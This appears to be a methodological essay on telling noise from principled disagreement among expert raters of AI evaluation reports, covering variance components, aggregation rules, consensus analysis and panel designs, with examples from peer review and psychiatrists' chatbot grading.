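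*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of the effect. It uses 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference where reviewers score each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution and then give an overall rating. Kitch and Shah fitted one function, which they call the community preference function, to predict the overall rating from the three scores. The overall ratings differed from the function's predictions by an average of 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In a simplified model of the conference, replacing every overall rating with the function's prediction changed about 16% of accept-or-reject decisions.

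Different weights are only one possible explanation for the 16%. A gap can also come from carelessness or from a consideration that the three criteria leave out, and Kitch and Shah acknowledge that some departures are valid. Rounding probably contributes too, because reviewers could give only even numbers while the function can predict any value. If the function predicted 5.1 for a paper, a reviewer who agreed with it perfectly would have to give a 6, which is 0.9 points away.

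Kitch and Shah also found that the reviewers' overall ratings were not a weighted sum of the criterion scores. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other scores were low, and about 1.2 when they were high. A similar pattern seems plausible for evaluation reports, since precise error bars add little when a test measures the wrong thing. This pattern could mislead an analyst who estimates weights separately for each rater, because two raters who follow the same rule would appear to have different weights if one graded strong reports and the other graded weak ones.

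### Does a stable deviation show disagreement about the framework?

It is tempting to think that repeated grading would solve the problem. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Occasion noise changes from one grading to the next, so it won't keep producing the same deviation.
2. A deviation that recurs must therefore come from something lasting in the rater.
3. In an expert, the lasting thing is a view of what a good report must do.
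4. Stable deviations therefore measure disagreement about the framework.

It is fairly safe to infer a lasting cause from a recurring grading pattern if raters have forgotten their earlier grades and the conditions vary. If someone always grades late on Friday, for example, tiredness could produce the same pattern each time. It is less safe to assume that the lasting cause is an expert's views on reporting, because experts have many other lasting traits.

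Raters can be consistently wrong. A rater might wrongly believe that the two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test are interchangeable, and give full credit to every report that names the test without saying which version it used. This rater will grade the same way next month, but would presumably revise the grades on learning how differently o3 scored on the two versions.

Differences in expertise are just as stable. A virologist may always notice when a threat model skips the hardest laboratory step, while a statistician may always miss it, even if both agree that a threat model should include that step. Lee's *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012) discusses a similar case, in which journal editors choose one reviewer for theory and another for statistics. The reviewers' scores may diverge because they are assessing different parts of the paper, and Lee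 regards this as an appropriate use of expertise.

Raters can also show halo effects, in which a general impression influences particular judgements. A rater who admires a developer may read its vague passages generously and a competitor's strictly. The admiration could last for years, yet its effect on criterion grades would appear in the report × rater interaction, along with the effects of a prolonged misreading or a day's bad mood.

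So stability isn't sufficient, but it does seem necessary, as long as the rater hasn't changed their mind between gradings. Someone who wavers between two readings of a criterion may apply one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. In repeated grading, this would count as occasion noise, which seems fair because the rater has no settled view to disagree with.

A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. A stable deviation is disagreement about the framework if it persists after the rater learns the facts the other raters knew, and if the rater can trace it to a reading, weight, standard or choice of criteria that they would defend. Grades alone can't establish this, but regrading combined with other tests can get closer.

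Experts can share a criterion and still disagree about how it applies, so it is a mistake to treat all their disagreement as a failure of measurement. Lee attributes this mistake to researchers who apply the standards of psychological testing to peer review and assume that each paper has a single underlying quality that good reviewers should agree on. In response, Lee cites the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who observed that two scientists can both value accuracy and still disagree about which theory is more accurate, because the definition of accuracy doesn't settle which phenomena matter most. Reviewers who both value novelty can likewise disagree about whether a paper is novel. Experts grading evaluation reports can disagree in the same way about terms like "sufficient detail".

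As evidence, Lee cites an analysis of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, in which pairs of reviewers rarely made the same criticisms. We would expect this if reviewers had different ideas of what matters, but also if each manuscript had twenty flaws and each reviewer, short of time, wrote down the first four they noticed. Lee concludes that nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement among reviewers is reasonable and how much is arbitrary.

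### Level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use different names for these components in their book *Noise* (2021). They define noise as "undesirable variability in judgments of the same problem" and divide it into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, illustrates level noise with judges, some of whom give longer sentences than others for bank robberies. Pattern noise is variation in how individuals respond to particular cases, and part of it is stable. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

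Level noise corresponds to the rater component, and stable pattern noise to the lasting part of the rater-by-report interaction. If each part is a variance, and all the raters grade the same reports, the equation from the crossed model becomes

variance of a single grade = report variance + level noise + stable pattern noise + occasion noise

The last two together make up that model's residual. The book tentatively suggests that the stable pattern is usually the largest of the three and that occasion noise is often a small share. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating relates to actual performance and that the rest is noise. Applying that fraction to evaluation reports would be risky, because managers often see different parts of an employee's work, whereas every rater can read the same report.

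Under these definitions, a thoughtful and lasting difference between raters about what a report must contain is noise. The term makes sense from the position of the person being judged, though it can sound insulting to the rater. *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, in Behavioral Scientist, gives the example of judges whose sentences for the same crime range from a month to seven years. Each judge may have a considered philosophy of punishment, but the defendant's sentence still depends on which judge was free that day.

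The same reasoning would apply if a regulator assigned one grader to each evaluation report and let the grade decide whether the report passed. The developer could reasonably complain about being assigned E instead of D, however good E's reasons were. Lee defends reasonable disagreement but accepts this point. She cites a study in which a new panel would have reversed about a quarter of the US National Science Foundation's funding decisions, and agrees that such outcomes depend on luck even when no reviewer is being arbitrary.

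Stable differences between raters are noise when an organisation treats its raters as interchangeable and presents their grades as its own single judgement, but they are part of the result when the organiser chose the raters because they see things differently, or wants to learn what experts think a good report should do. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein don't object to variation among film reviewers, and they warn that removing noise can also remove information that only some individuals have. They define noise as undesirable variation, and whether variation is undesirable depends on what the grades are for, which an analyst can't calculate from the grades.

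### What to do about each cause

Adding raters helps most with errors that are independent across raters, such as occasion noise and most misreadings. Raters can often fix misreadings more easily by noting the passages behind each grade, as Reed and colleagues did, and then comparing notes. A rater who missed a table, for example, will usually concede the mistake at once.

When raters are severe out of habit, the remedy is training on shared examples, so that a 6 means roughly the same thing to everyone. An analyst can also subtract each rater's estimated effect from their grades, but this is safe only if the effect comes from habit. In the second version of the weighting example, the adjustment would raise E's grades by 0.8 and lower D's by 0.8, which would hide E's complaint that both reports handle uncertainty badly. Training carries a related risk, because raters may learn to reproduce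 the trainer's framework while keeping their own opinions, and their grades would then agree more even though they still disagree.

Raters with lasting misunderstandings also need training, or at least someone to point out the error. If raters differ because of unequal expertise, the organiser can give each rater the criteria they know best, or have the virologist brief the others before they grade.

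A clearer rubric is the natural remedy when raters read the criteria differently or apply different standards. If the rubric says that a report must give confidence intervals, raters no longer have to decide what counts as stating uncertainty. The organisers have settled the dispute by choosing a side, which is legitimate if they have the authority to set the standard, but they haven't persuaded the raters who disagreed.

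Rules for weighting are harder to write. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes an attempt at AAAI 2013, an AI conference whose organisers preferred exciting but imperfect papers to safe ones. Reviewers scored eight criteria from 1 to 6, and the instructions told them to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1 on any. A clearly written but otherwise poor paper would have qualified, and many reviewers ignored the instructions.

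One alternative Lee suggests is to drop criteria that don't serve the institution's goals. The journal *PLOS ONE*, for instance, asks reviewers to judge technical soundness but not significance. STREAM similarly covers only the quality of reporting in evaluation reports, so raters don't have to weigh it against the quality of the test. Lee also suggests scoring criteria separately and leaving the final selection to editors. Separate scoring seems better when raters weight the criteria differently or reject one altogether. The organiser can publish the grades for each criterion, followed by an overall grade under each framework that has serious support.

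### The dispute over averaging

Most grading schemes average instead, and there is a good case for doing so. If an organiser wants to know the mean view of a population of experts, the average grade from a random sample estimates it, more accurately as the sample grows. Individual raters' slips tend to cancel out. Every rater has the same influence, and nobody has to decide whose framework is correct. Generalizability theory also defines its universe score as an average.

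The case against it is clearest when the panel is divided. Suppose five raters share D's weights and five share E's. Reports 2 and 3 both average 5.0, the grade they would get from a rater who weighted the two criteria equally, but no one on the panel weights them that way. With ten raters, the standard error of each average is 0.40. Forty raters would reduce it to 0.19, but no rater's opinion would be any closer to 5.0.

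The average also depends on whom the organiser invited. With seven raters like D and three like E, report 2 beats report 3 by 5.48 to 4.52. With three like D and seven like E, it loses by the same margin. The average is a faithful measure of the field's opinion if the panel is a random sample of the field, but if the organiser picked the panel by hand, the ranking may reflect little more than that choice.

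Raters can also manipulate an average. Noothigattu and colleagues give the example of two reviewers whose honest scores for a paper are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If the first reviewer reports a 2 instead, the average rises to 1, the score that reviewer honestly thinks the paper deserves.

Their own proposal keeps each reviewer's criterion scores and replaces the reviewer's way of combining them. It looks for a single function *f* that turns criterion scores into an overall score. The function must never give a paper a lower score for doing better on a criterion. Among the functions that satisfy this condition, it chooses one with the smallest total loss:

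loss = { Σ over reviewers [ Σ over that reviewer's papers |overall score − *f*(criterion scores)|^*p* ]^(*q*/*p*) }^(1/*q*)

The number *p* controls how the gaps within one reviewer's scores combine, and *q* controls how the results combine across reviewers. Noothigattu and colleagues have no true answer to test the function against, so they choose *p* and *q* to satisfy three conditions. If all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, *f* must give it that score. If, when two papers' scores are sorted, each of one paper's scores is at least as high as the other's in the same position, *f* must not put the first paper lower. No reviewer should be able to pull *f* towards their own opinion by misreporting it.

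They prove that only *p* = *q* = 1 satisfies all three. Some reasonable-looking alternatives fail in surprising ways. With *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, for example, a paper that three reviewers score 2, 0 and 0 can get 0.25, while one they score 0, 1 and 0 gets 0.30.

The proof concerns reviewers who all grade the same papers and agree on every criterion score, as D and E do. In that situation, the winning method gives each report the median of its overall grades. The median resists exaggeration, but on a divided panel it follows the majority. With three raters like D and two like E, report 2 gets 6.2 and report 3 gets 3.8, the same grades they would get without the E-like raters. Replacing one D-like rater with an E-like rater swaps the two grades, whereas the mean grade of report 2 would only move from 5.24 to 4.76. With an even split, the method's tie-breaking rule picks the lower grade, so both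 reports get 3.8.

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. The papers it selected overlapped with the accepted papers by 79.2%. They think the method's selection is better because it represents the community's opinion, but this is an advantage only if such an opinion exists. Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, find a trade-off between satisfying some of the conditions and capturing what most reviewers agree on. Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, to argue that grant reviewers often can't avoid commensuration bias.

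Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a conference could instead learn separate functions for different groups, such as theoretical and applied researchers, but they leave the computation as an open problem. It may also be hard to find the right groups. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), where evaluators graded written reviews, separate functions for each type of evaluator fitted the data no better than one function for all of them (the average gap was 0.465 with separate functions and 0.456 with one). Biosecurity specialists and benchmark designers might similarly disagree among themselves as much as with each other.

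Lee argues that the community's weights can be biased even if every reviewer shares them, because she judges weights by whether they serve the goals of science. In an analysis of 32,546 applications to the National Institutes of Health, a one-point change in the score for a project's approach moved the overall score nearly five times as much as a one-point change in the score for innovation. Lee considers this a bad result for an agency that says it wants to foster creative discoveries. If experts on AI evaluations all gave too little weight to uncertainty, their grades would agree, and neither the mean nor the median would reveal the mistake.

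Publishing a grade under each framework avoids a compromise, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to pass or fail a report. Someone then has to choose the weights, preferably in public and before seeing the reports. Many comparisons won't depend on that choice. For example, a report with a 9 for its threat model and an 8 for uncertainty would rank at least as high as reports 2 and 3 under any rule that never penalises a better criterion score, so D and E could publish that part of the ranking together.

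## Data that tell noise from disagreement about the framework

In the invented example, rater C gave report 2 a 3, one point lower than C's severity predicts. C graded that report only once, so the table can't show whether the difference was noise or a considered objection. The organiser has to collect more data to find out.

### A second blind round

Suppose all three raters grade all four reports again without remembering their first grades. Every grade might repeat, or B and C might change their grades for reports 2 and 3 while the other eight grades stay the same.

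| | First round | Second round if every grade repeats | Second round if B and C change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's grade for report 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| B's grade for report 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C's grade for report 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C's grade for report 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The analyst can now estimate occasion noise directly by averaging the variance of each rater's two grades for the same report, which is half their squared difference. If every grade repeats, the estimate is zero. If B and C change, four of the twelve pairs of grades differ by 2 points and have a variance of 2 each, so the noise component is 8 / 12 = 0.67.

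The interaction estimate starts from the average of each rater's two grades for a report. The analyst calculates the residuals of these averages, squares them, counts each one twice because it stands for two grades, and divides the total by the same 6 degrees of freedom as before. The averages still contain some noise, so

expected mean square for interaction = 2 × interaction variance + noise variance

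If every grade repeats, the residuals are the same as in the first round. The mean square is 2 × 4 / 6 = 1.33, and the interaction component is (1.33 − 0) / 2 = 0.67. If B and C change, their averages equal the model's predictions. For instance, B's 6 and 4 for report 2 average to the predicted 5. The mean square is then 0, and the interaction estimate is (0 − 0.67) / 2 = −0.33.

Analysts would usually report this negative estimate as 0. Negative estimates are common when the true component is small. If there were no interaction and the noise were normally distributed, this design would give one about half the time. A mixed model, which doesn't allow negative variances, would drop the interaction and estimate the noise variance at 0.44, because it would divide the same total of 8 by 18 degrees of freedom instead of 12. A large negative estimate deserves a closer look, though, because the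 method assumes that noise in the two rounds is unrelated. That would be false if a rater vaguely remembered being harsh and tried to compensate.

The first round was identical in both cases. Its residual variance of 0.67 is the sum of interaction and noise, and the first-round grades can't show how much of it is each. The split matters for planning because having the same raters grade again averages out their noise but not their interactions. For relative use, the error variance of an average over three raters and two rounds is interaction / 3 + noise / 6, which is 0.22 if every grade repeats and 0.11 if B and C change.

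It is hard to make the second round blind. Essay markers see hundreds of similar scripts, but an expert who has spent a day on a long system card will probably remember it. Memory pulls the second grade towards the first, so the estimate of noise comes out too low and the estimate of interaction too high. An organiser can wait several weeks, mix the repeats with new reports, or ask for a second grade on one section only. None of these steps is certain to work, so it's safest to treat the noise estimate as a minimum.

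If C gives report 2 a 3 again, a passing mood probably doesn't explain the score, but a lasting misunderstanding or a gap in expertise still might.

### Grades by criterion, with stated weights

Raters D and E agreed on every criterion score but gave opposite overall grades. E may weight the criteria differently from D, or may have entered two grades in the wrong rows. Asking E to state the weights before grading would separate these explanations. If E gives uncertainty a weight of 0.7, report 2 should get the 3.8 that E recorded. If E gives it 0.3, the report should get 6.2, so E either made a mistake or didn't use the stated weights.

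People often don't know what weights they use, so it helps to estimate the weights from their grades as well as asking them. Cai (2015), in *Weight-Based Classification of Raters and Rater Cognition in an EFL Speaking Test*, derived the weights of 126 raters of spoken English from their overall judgements in a task. An organiser could do something similar by asking raters to grade invented score profiles, such as "threat model 8, uncertainty 2", each of which takes seconds to grade instead of the day a report takes. There have to be more profiles than criteria, preferably many more, so this works better with five broad criteria than with STREAM's 28.

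Another option is not to let raters set the weights. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied the security of a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments. Eight raters filled in 21 metrics and factors for each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity score and band, so any disagreement came from the ratings and not from arithmetic or the choice of band. The drawback is that the agreement figures can't show whether the raters accept the severity formula.

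Criterion grades are less informative if raters let an overall impression decide them all. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a bank's panel that scored ten AI platforms on nine criteria after watching demonstrations. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the criterion scores vary together, was 0.98, and eight of the nine criteria had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, because skills as different as managing memory and supporting open protocols shouldn't be so closely correlated. But some platforms may be better at most things, and panel averages can't rule that out.

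A halo also weakens the check on stated weights. If E gives a report a 5 on every criterion, any set of weights will produce a 5 overall. Ali and colleagues recalculated their totals with two other sets of weights, and the three broad tiers of platforms stayed the same, with some movement within them. Microsoft and Writer had tied at 63.0, but weights that favoured developers' needs put Writer ahead by 63.7 to 61.1. The stability of the tiers is reassuring about the ranking, but one would expect some of that stability if all nine criteria measured the same impression.

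### Regrading under an assigned framework

A more direct test is to give two raters the same framework and ask them to grade again. Suppose D and E regrade report 2 with equal weights for the threat model and uncertainty. Both should now give it a 5. If they do, the gap of 2.4 points disappears, which is good evidence that the weights caused it.

Suppose instead that E shares D's weights but missed an appendix, and so gives the threat model a 4 where D gives it an 8. Their first grades would be 3.4 and 6.2, and their regrades 3 and 5. Most of the gap remains, as expected, but it shrinks from 2.8 to 2.0 points because the assigned weights make the threat model count for less. This happens even though D and E have the same framework. A partial reduction is therefore weak evidence unless the analyst works out how large a reduction each explanation predicts.

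A second reading can also narrow the gaps between raters' grades even without a change of framework, since raters may notice an appendix they missed the first time. The organiser should therefore pick some raters at random to regrade under their own frameworks. The effect of the assigned framework is the change in the other raters' grades beyond the change in this group's.

The method assumes that experts can apply a standard they don't hold. Evidence from essay marking is mildly encouraging. Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 raters to self-paced or collaborative training in a common standard, then had them all score the same fifty essays. More than 99% of the scores were within a point of those that experts had agreed on. However, agreement within a point is a loose test on a short scale, and because both groups received training, the study doesn't show how the raters would have scored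 without it. Experts with firm public opinions about AI evaluations may also find it harder to put those opinions aside.

No one appears to have tried this with AI evaluation reports. Doing it for a whole set of reports would be laborious, so it makes most sense for the few grades the panel disagrees on most. The assigned framework also has to be specific, or D and E will fill the gaps with their own standards.

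### Written reasons, coded blind

If each rater explains their mark in a sentence, the organiser can usually tell whether two marks of "not satisfied" have the same cause. A coder can then turn these explanations into data by sorting them into categories, such as a missed passage, a different reading of the criterion, a higher standard, or an objection to the criterion itself.

The coder shouldn't know the grades or who wrote the reasons. A coder who sees a 3 from an expert known to be strict will tend to find strictness in the explanation. Phrases like "this barely deserves a pass" reveal the grade, so the organiser has to remove them before coding starts.

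The coding of raters' reasons needs its own reliability check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, preregistered a plan to code at least 30 AI alignment papers with a fixed codebook and two coders, one of them recruited from outside. The same precautions would suit raters' reasons. The reasons also need to be specific, because "discusses its uncertainty" could be true or false of the same paper, depending on the standard applied. In Navaie's early results, nine of ten papers in a pilot had a substantive discussion of limitations, but in a separate audit of eight papers, scores were near zero on a principle that calls for structured registers of uncertainties and quantified statements of the remaining risk.

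The reasons raters give have two weaknesses that better coding won't fix. Raters may grade on instinct and justify the grade afterwards. Raters also leave things out, so a coder can't tell whether a rater who never mentions the appendix missed it or thought it unimportant. A short list of factual questions after grading ("Did you read the table of thresholds in the appendix?") solves much of the second problem, provided raters can't then change their grades.

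### Predictions of other raters' grades

Before any discussion, each rater predicts the average grade that the others will give each report. This is the easiest extra data to collect, since it is only one number per report. The others gave report 2 an average of 6. If C predicted 6 but gave it a 3, C knew that the grade was unusual, which fits a considered disagreement. If C predicted 3, C probably thought the report's faults were plain to everyone, which fits a misreading better.

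Neither inference is safe. C might know from experience that C is a harsh marker, and so predict the gap correctly without having any view about this report. C might also have found a real flaw and expected the others to miss it. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, so someone with an unusual framework may predict agreement. Predictions are most useful when C also gives reasons, since together they show whether C thinks the others have missed something or want something different.

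Statisticians have mostly used such predictions to improve collective judgements. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) combines people's answers with their predictions of other people's answers. It works even for a single question, which would suit an organiser with only one disputed report, but it doesn't explain why people gave different answers.

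### Finding out whether raters share one view

The evidence so far concerns individual raters. Anthropologists have a method, cultural consensus analysis, for testing whether a whole group shares a view. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) sets it out for fieldwork in which the researcher knows neither the right answers to the questions nor which informants know them. For evaluation reports, a question could be whether a particular report satisfies a particular criterion.

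The method makes three assumptions. There is one correct answer to each question for everyone in the group, people answer independently, and the questions are equally difficult. Each person has a "competence", the probability that they know an answer instead of guessing. Two people can match because both know the answer or because of a lucky guess. With yes-or-no questions, if their competences are *D*₁ and *D*₂,

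probability of a match = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) / 2

so *D*₁*D*₂ is twice the match rate minus 1. In one of the paper's examples, two students gave the same answer to 34 of 40 general-knowledge questions. Their match rate was 0.85, so the product of their competences is about 0.70. One pair can't reveal both competences, but three or more people provide enough pairs. The analyst then infers the answers, giving more weight to competent people.

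This works well when its assumptions hold. Romney and colleagues gave the 40 questions to 41 students, and the competences they estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with estimates from the students' actual scores. The inferred key was wrong on one question, where most students made the same mistake. A key inferred from only four students was still right on 37 of the 40 questions.

The check on the first assumption is more useful than the answers for separating noise from disagreement. The analyst puts the corrected match rates for all pairs into a table and runs a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that could explain the rates. If everyone shares one answer key, the first factor should be several times as large as the second, and everyone should have a positive value on it.

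The check passed on one set of data from Guatemala and failed on another. Informants sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, so the informants evidently shared a view. They also sorted the diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies. This time the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values on the first. Romney and colleagues wondered whether there were two rival traditions and analysed the other 12 informants separately, but those 12 didn't share a view either. A panel of graders could likewise fail the check without being split into two schools.

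The check can also pass when the raters are split into two camps. For example, a panel might have six equally competent raters, three in each camp. The camps agree on what verdict 80% of the items deserve and take opposite views on the other 20%. Pairs within a camp match on 85% of items, and pairs from different camps match on 71%. After the correction, these figures are 0.70 and 0.42. The first factor is then four times as large as the second, and all six raters have positive values on it. An analyst could conclude that the panel shares one framework, although it splits on a fifth of the items. The second factor would reveal the split, because one camp has positive values on it and the other has negative values.

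"Competence" is a misleading word for a panel like this, because the model assumes a single answer key, so an expert who disagrees with the majority on principle looks the same as one who guesses a lot. The estimates can also vary by luck. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) warns that the model can show substantial differences in competence where none exist, and provides a test for this. Having raters answer the same questions twice would help identify principled dissenters. Romney and colleagues cite James Boster's study of people naming manioc plants in a garden, in which those who agreed most with the group were also the most consistent when retested. A rater who is consistent but disagrees with the panel is an exception to that pattern, and that rater's reasons are the most worth reading.

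The method needs few raters if they share a view. Nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. At an average of 0.5, 23 are needed. But these numbers assume that everyone shares one answer key, and an organiser who wants to know whether there are two will need more raters. Strict graders also violate an assumption of the basic model, that people who don't know an answer guess yes and no equally often, because they usually say no when in doubt. Romney and colleagues suggest comparing the results with a version based on covariance, which isn't affected by such habits.

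Later versions no longer assume a single answer key. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) builds on a model by Anders and colleagues that handles answers on a continuous scale and allows several consensuses. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) adds information from neural networks about the items people judge, and reports good results even when each person judges only some of them. These models are closer to what an organiser wants, but they require more estimation, and a panel of seven has only seven people to divide into groups.

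### Rater types

Language testers have looked for groups more simply, by clustering raters according to what they care about. Eckes, in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, found that raters of a German-language exam differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings. In 2008 he asked 64 raters of the exam's writing section how important they considered nine criteria, and sorted them into six types with different priorities. Cai's 126 raters fell into three types, one oriented towards form, one towards content, and one balanced. Cai then had a smaller sample from each type grade real test takers and justify the grades, a sensible check that the types aren't just a product of the clustering.

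Clustering methods find groups in almost any data, so they need far more raters than most panels on AI evaluations have. There are 63 ways to divide seven people into two groups, and one of them is likely to look convincing by chance.

A small panel can give stronger evidence of a real division between raters if the organiser names the groups in advance. Suppose a panel has three biosecurity specialists and four benchmark designers, and the organiser predicts that raters will agree more within each group than across them. Seven raters can be split into groups of three and four in 35 ways, so the predicted split would fit the grades best by luck only 1 time in 35, or about 3%. Six raters can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the predicted split would fit best by luck 10% of the time.

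### A plan for a small panel

A panel of eight could grade sixteen reports as follows.

| | Reports | Who grades them | Number of grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common set | 4 | All eight raters | 32 |
| First batch | 6 | Raters 1 to 4 | 24 |
| Second batch | 6 | Raters 5 to 8 | 24 |
| Blind repeats | 3 for each rater | The same rater again | 24 |

This takes 104 grades. A crossed design would take 128 and still couldn't separate interaction from noise.

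Both groups of raters grade the common set, so their strictness can be compared. If the first group's grades for its own batch are a point lower on average, its reports may be worse or its raters may be stricter. If its grades for the common reports are also a point lower, strictness is the more likely explanation. With the residual variance from the example (0.67), the estimated difference between the groups would have a standard error of 0.29 points with four common reports and 0.58 with one. The common reports should be varied, because raters who are strict about a short report on one benchmark may not be equally strict about a long report on many benchmarks.

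Aviv and colleagues used a linked design of this kind. All eight participants rated five common threats, and each also rated one of two batches of ten. Two people from academia and two from industry rated each batch, so a difference between the batches couldn't come from an uneven mix of backgrounds. The design needed 120 ratings, where a crossed design would have needed 200, and 111 of the 120 fell in the same severity band as the original rater's scores. Aviv and colleagues don't report repeat ratings, so we can't tell how many of the nine mismatches would have disappeared if the same participants had rated the threats again.

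The 24 blind repeats would estimate the panel's average noise with a standard error of about 29% of its value, which is precise enough to tell whether noise makes up most of the residual or very little of it. Three repeats per rater are far too few to conclude that any one rater is careless. The organiser should choose the repeats at random, because repeating only the strangest grades would exaggerate the noise.

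The order of the work also matters. Raters state their weights and their reading of each criterion before they open a report. They then grade alone, note their reasons and predict the average of the others' grades. The blind repeats follow some weeks later, and raters then regrade the few cases with the largest gaps under an assigned framework. Discussion comes last, and the organiser keeps the grades given before it.

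Every grade needs a code that identifies its rater across all the reports. Without one, an evaluator can underestimate how many ratings are needed, as Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings of chatbot conversations and online comments to see how many it would take to tell a better AI model from a slightly worse one. In one dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of twenty. When the simulation ignored this, 500 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy. When it kept the batches and their raters together, it took 2,500. Twenty ratings from one strict person all reflect the same strictness, so they provide less information than twenty from different people. Pandita and colleagues studied large pools of ordinary raters, but the reasoning applies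 even more strongly to a panel of eight, where one person provides an eighth of the grades.

Organisers often lose this information because they keep only the averages. Ali and colleagues recommend reporting agreement between raters, but couldn't calculate it themselves because nobody had kept the individual scores. Aviv and colleagues replaced names with codes, which gives some protection to raters who want to grade frankly. Codes protect raters less when the panel is small and its members are public figures, because a reader may recognise the only rater who always asks for confidence intervals. In that case the organiser can publish the variance components and let an independent analyst check the individual grades in confidence.

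## What studies of expert raters have found

Most studies of expert raters are not about AI evaluation reports. Five are similar enough to be informative, though each differs from report grading in important ways.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded chatbots' replies to messages about mental health problems. The task resembles grading evaluation reports in that it concerns AI safety and the rubric left room for professional opinion. But the replies were far shorter than a system card, and the psychiatrists were grading a model's answers rather than a report on an evaluation.

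Two studies examine peer review of long technical documents. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analysed reviews of machine-learning papers, and *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews of grant applications. These reviewers had to weigh arguments and evidence, much like someone grading a system card. However, they were helping to choose the best documents for a limited number of places, whereas a system card grader checks whether each document discloses enough.

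The other two studies are small preprints. In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), experts judged whether packages of instructions and code for AI agents were ready for release. They could run the packages, whereas someone grading an evaluation report can usually only read it. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors looked through software projects' files for evidence of security measures. This task comes closest to grading a report against STREAM, but the comparison of assessors covered only two projects.

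| Study | What received a grade | Raters per item | Reliability of one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | One criterion for one chatbot reply | 3 | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Cortes and Lawrence | One conference paper | At least 3 | 0.46 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | One grant application | 3 to 5 on average | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Hou and colleagues | One package for AI agents | 2 | 0.30 |
| Huang and colleagues | One security control in one project | 2 | 0.73 |

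The last column gives the absolute coefficient for a single rater, or its nearest equivalent. The figures for the conference papers and the security controls are calculated from the published variance components and scores. Of these two, the 0.46 is probably too high, and the 0.73 measures something narrower than it seems to.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. They varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages.

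In a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists went through the scales, graded practice replies and discussed why their grades differed. Each then graded all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them, on eight criteria scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). This crossed design produced 8,640 grades. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

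| Criterion | Reliability of one grade | Krippendorff's alpha | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
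| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All criteria pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

The reliability figures are ICC(2,1). Every criterion falls below 0.40, which is poor by a common rule of thumb. Averaging the three psychiatrists' grades raises the figures only to between 0.22 (boundaries) and 0.56 (active listening).

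The pooled figure is higher than the figures for six of the eight criteria, probably because it counts differences between criteria as differences between items. For example, all three psychiatrists graded boundaries lower than relevance, and this shared pattern makes them look more consistent than they were on any one criterion.

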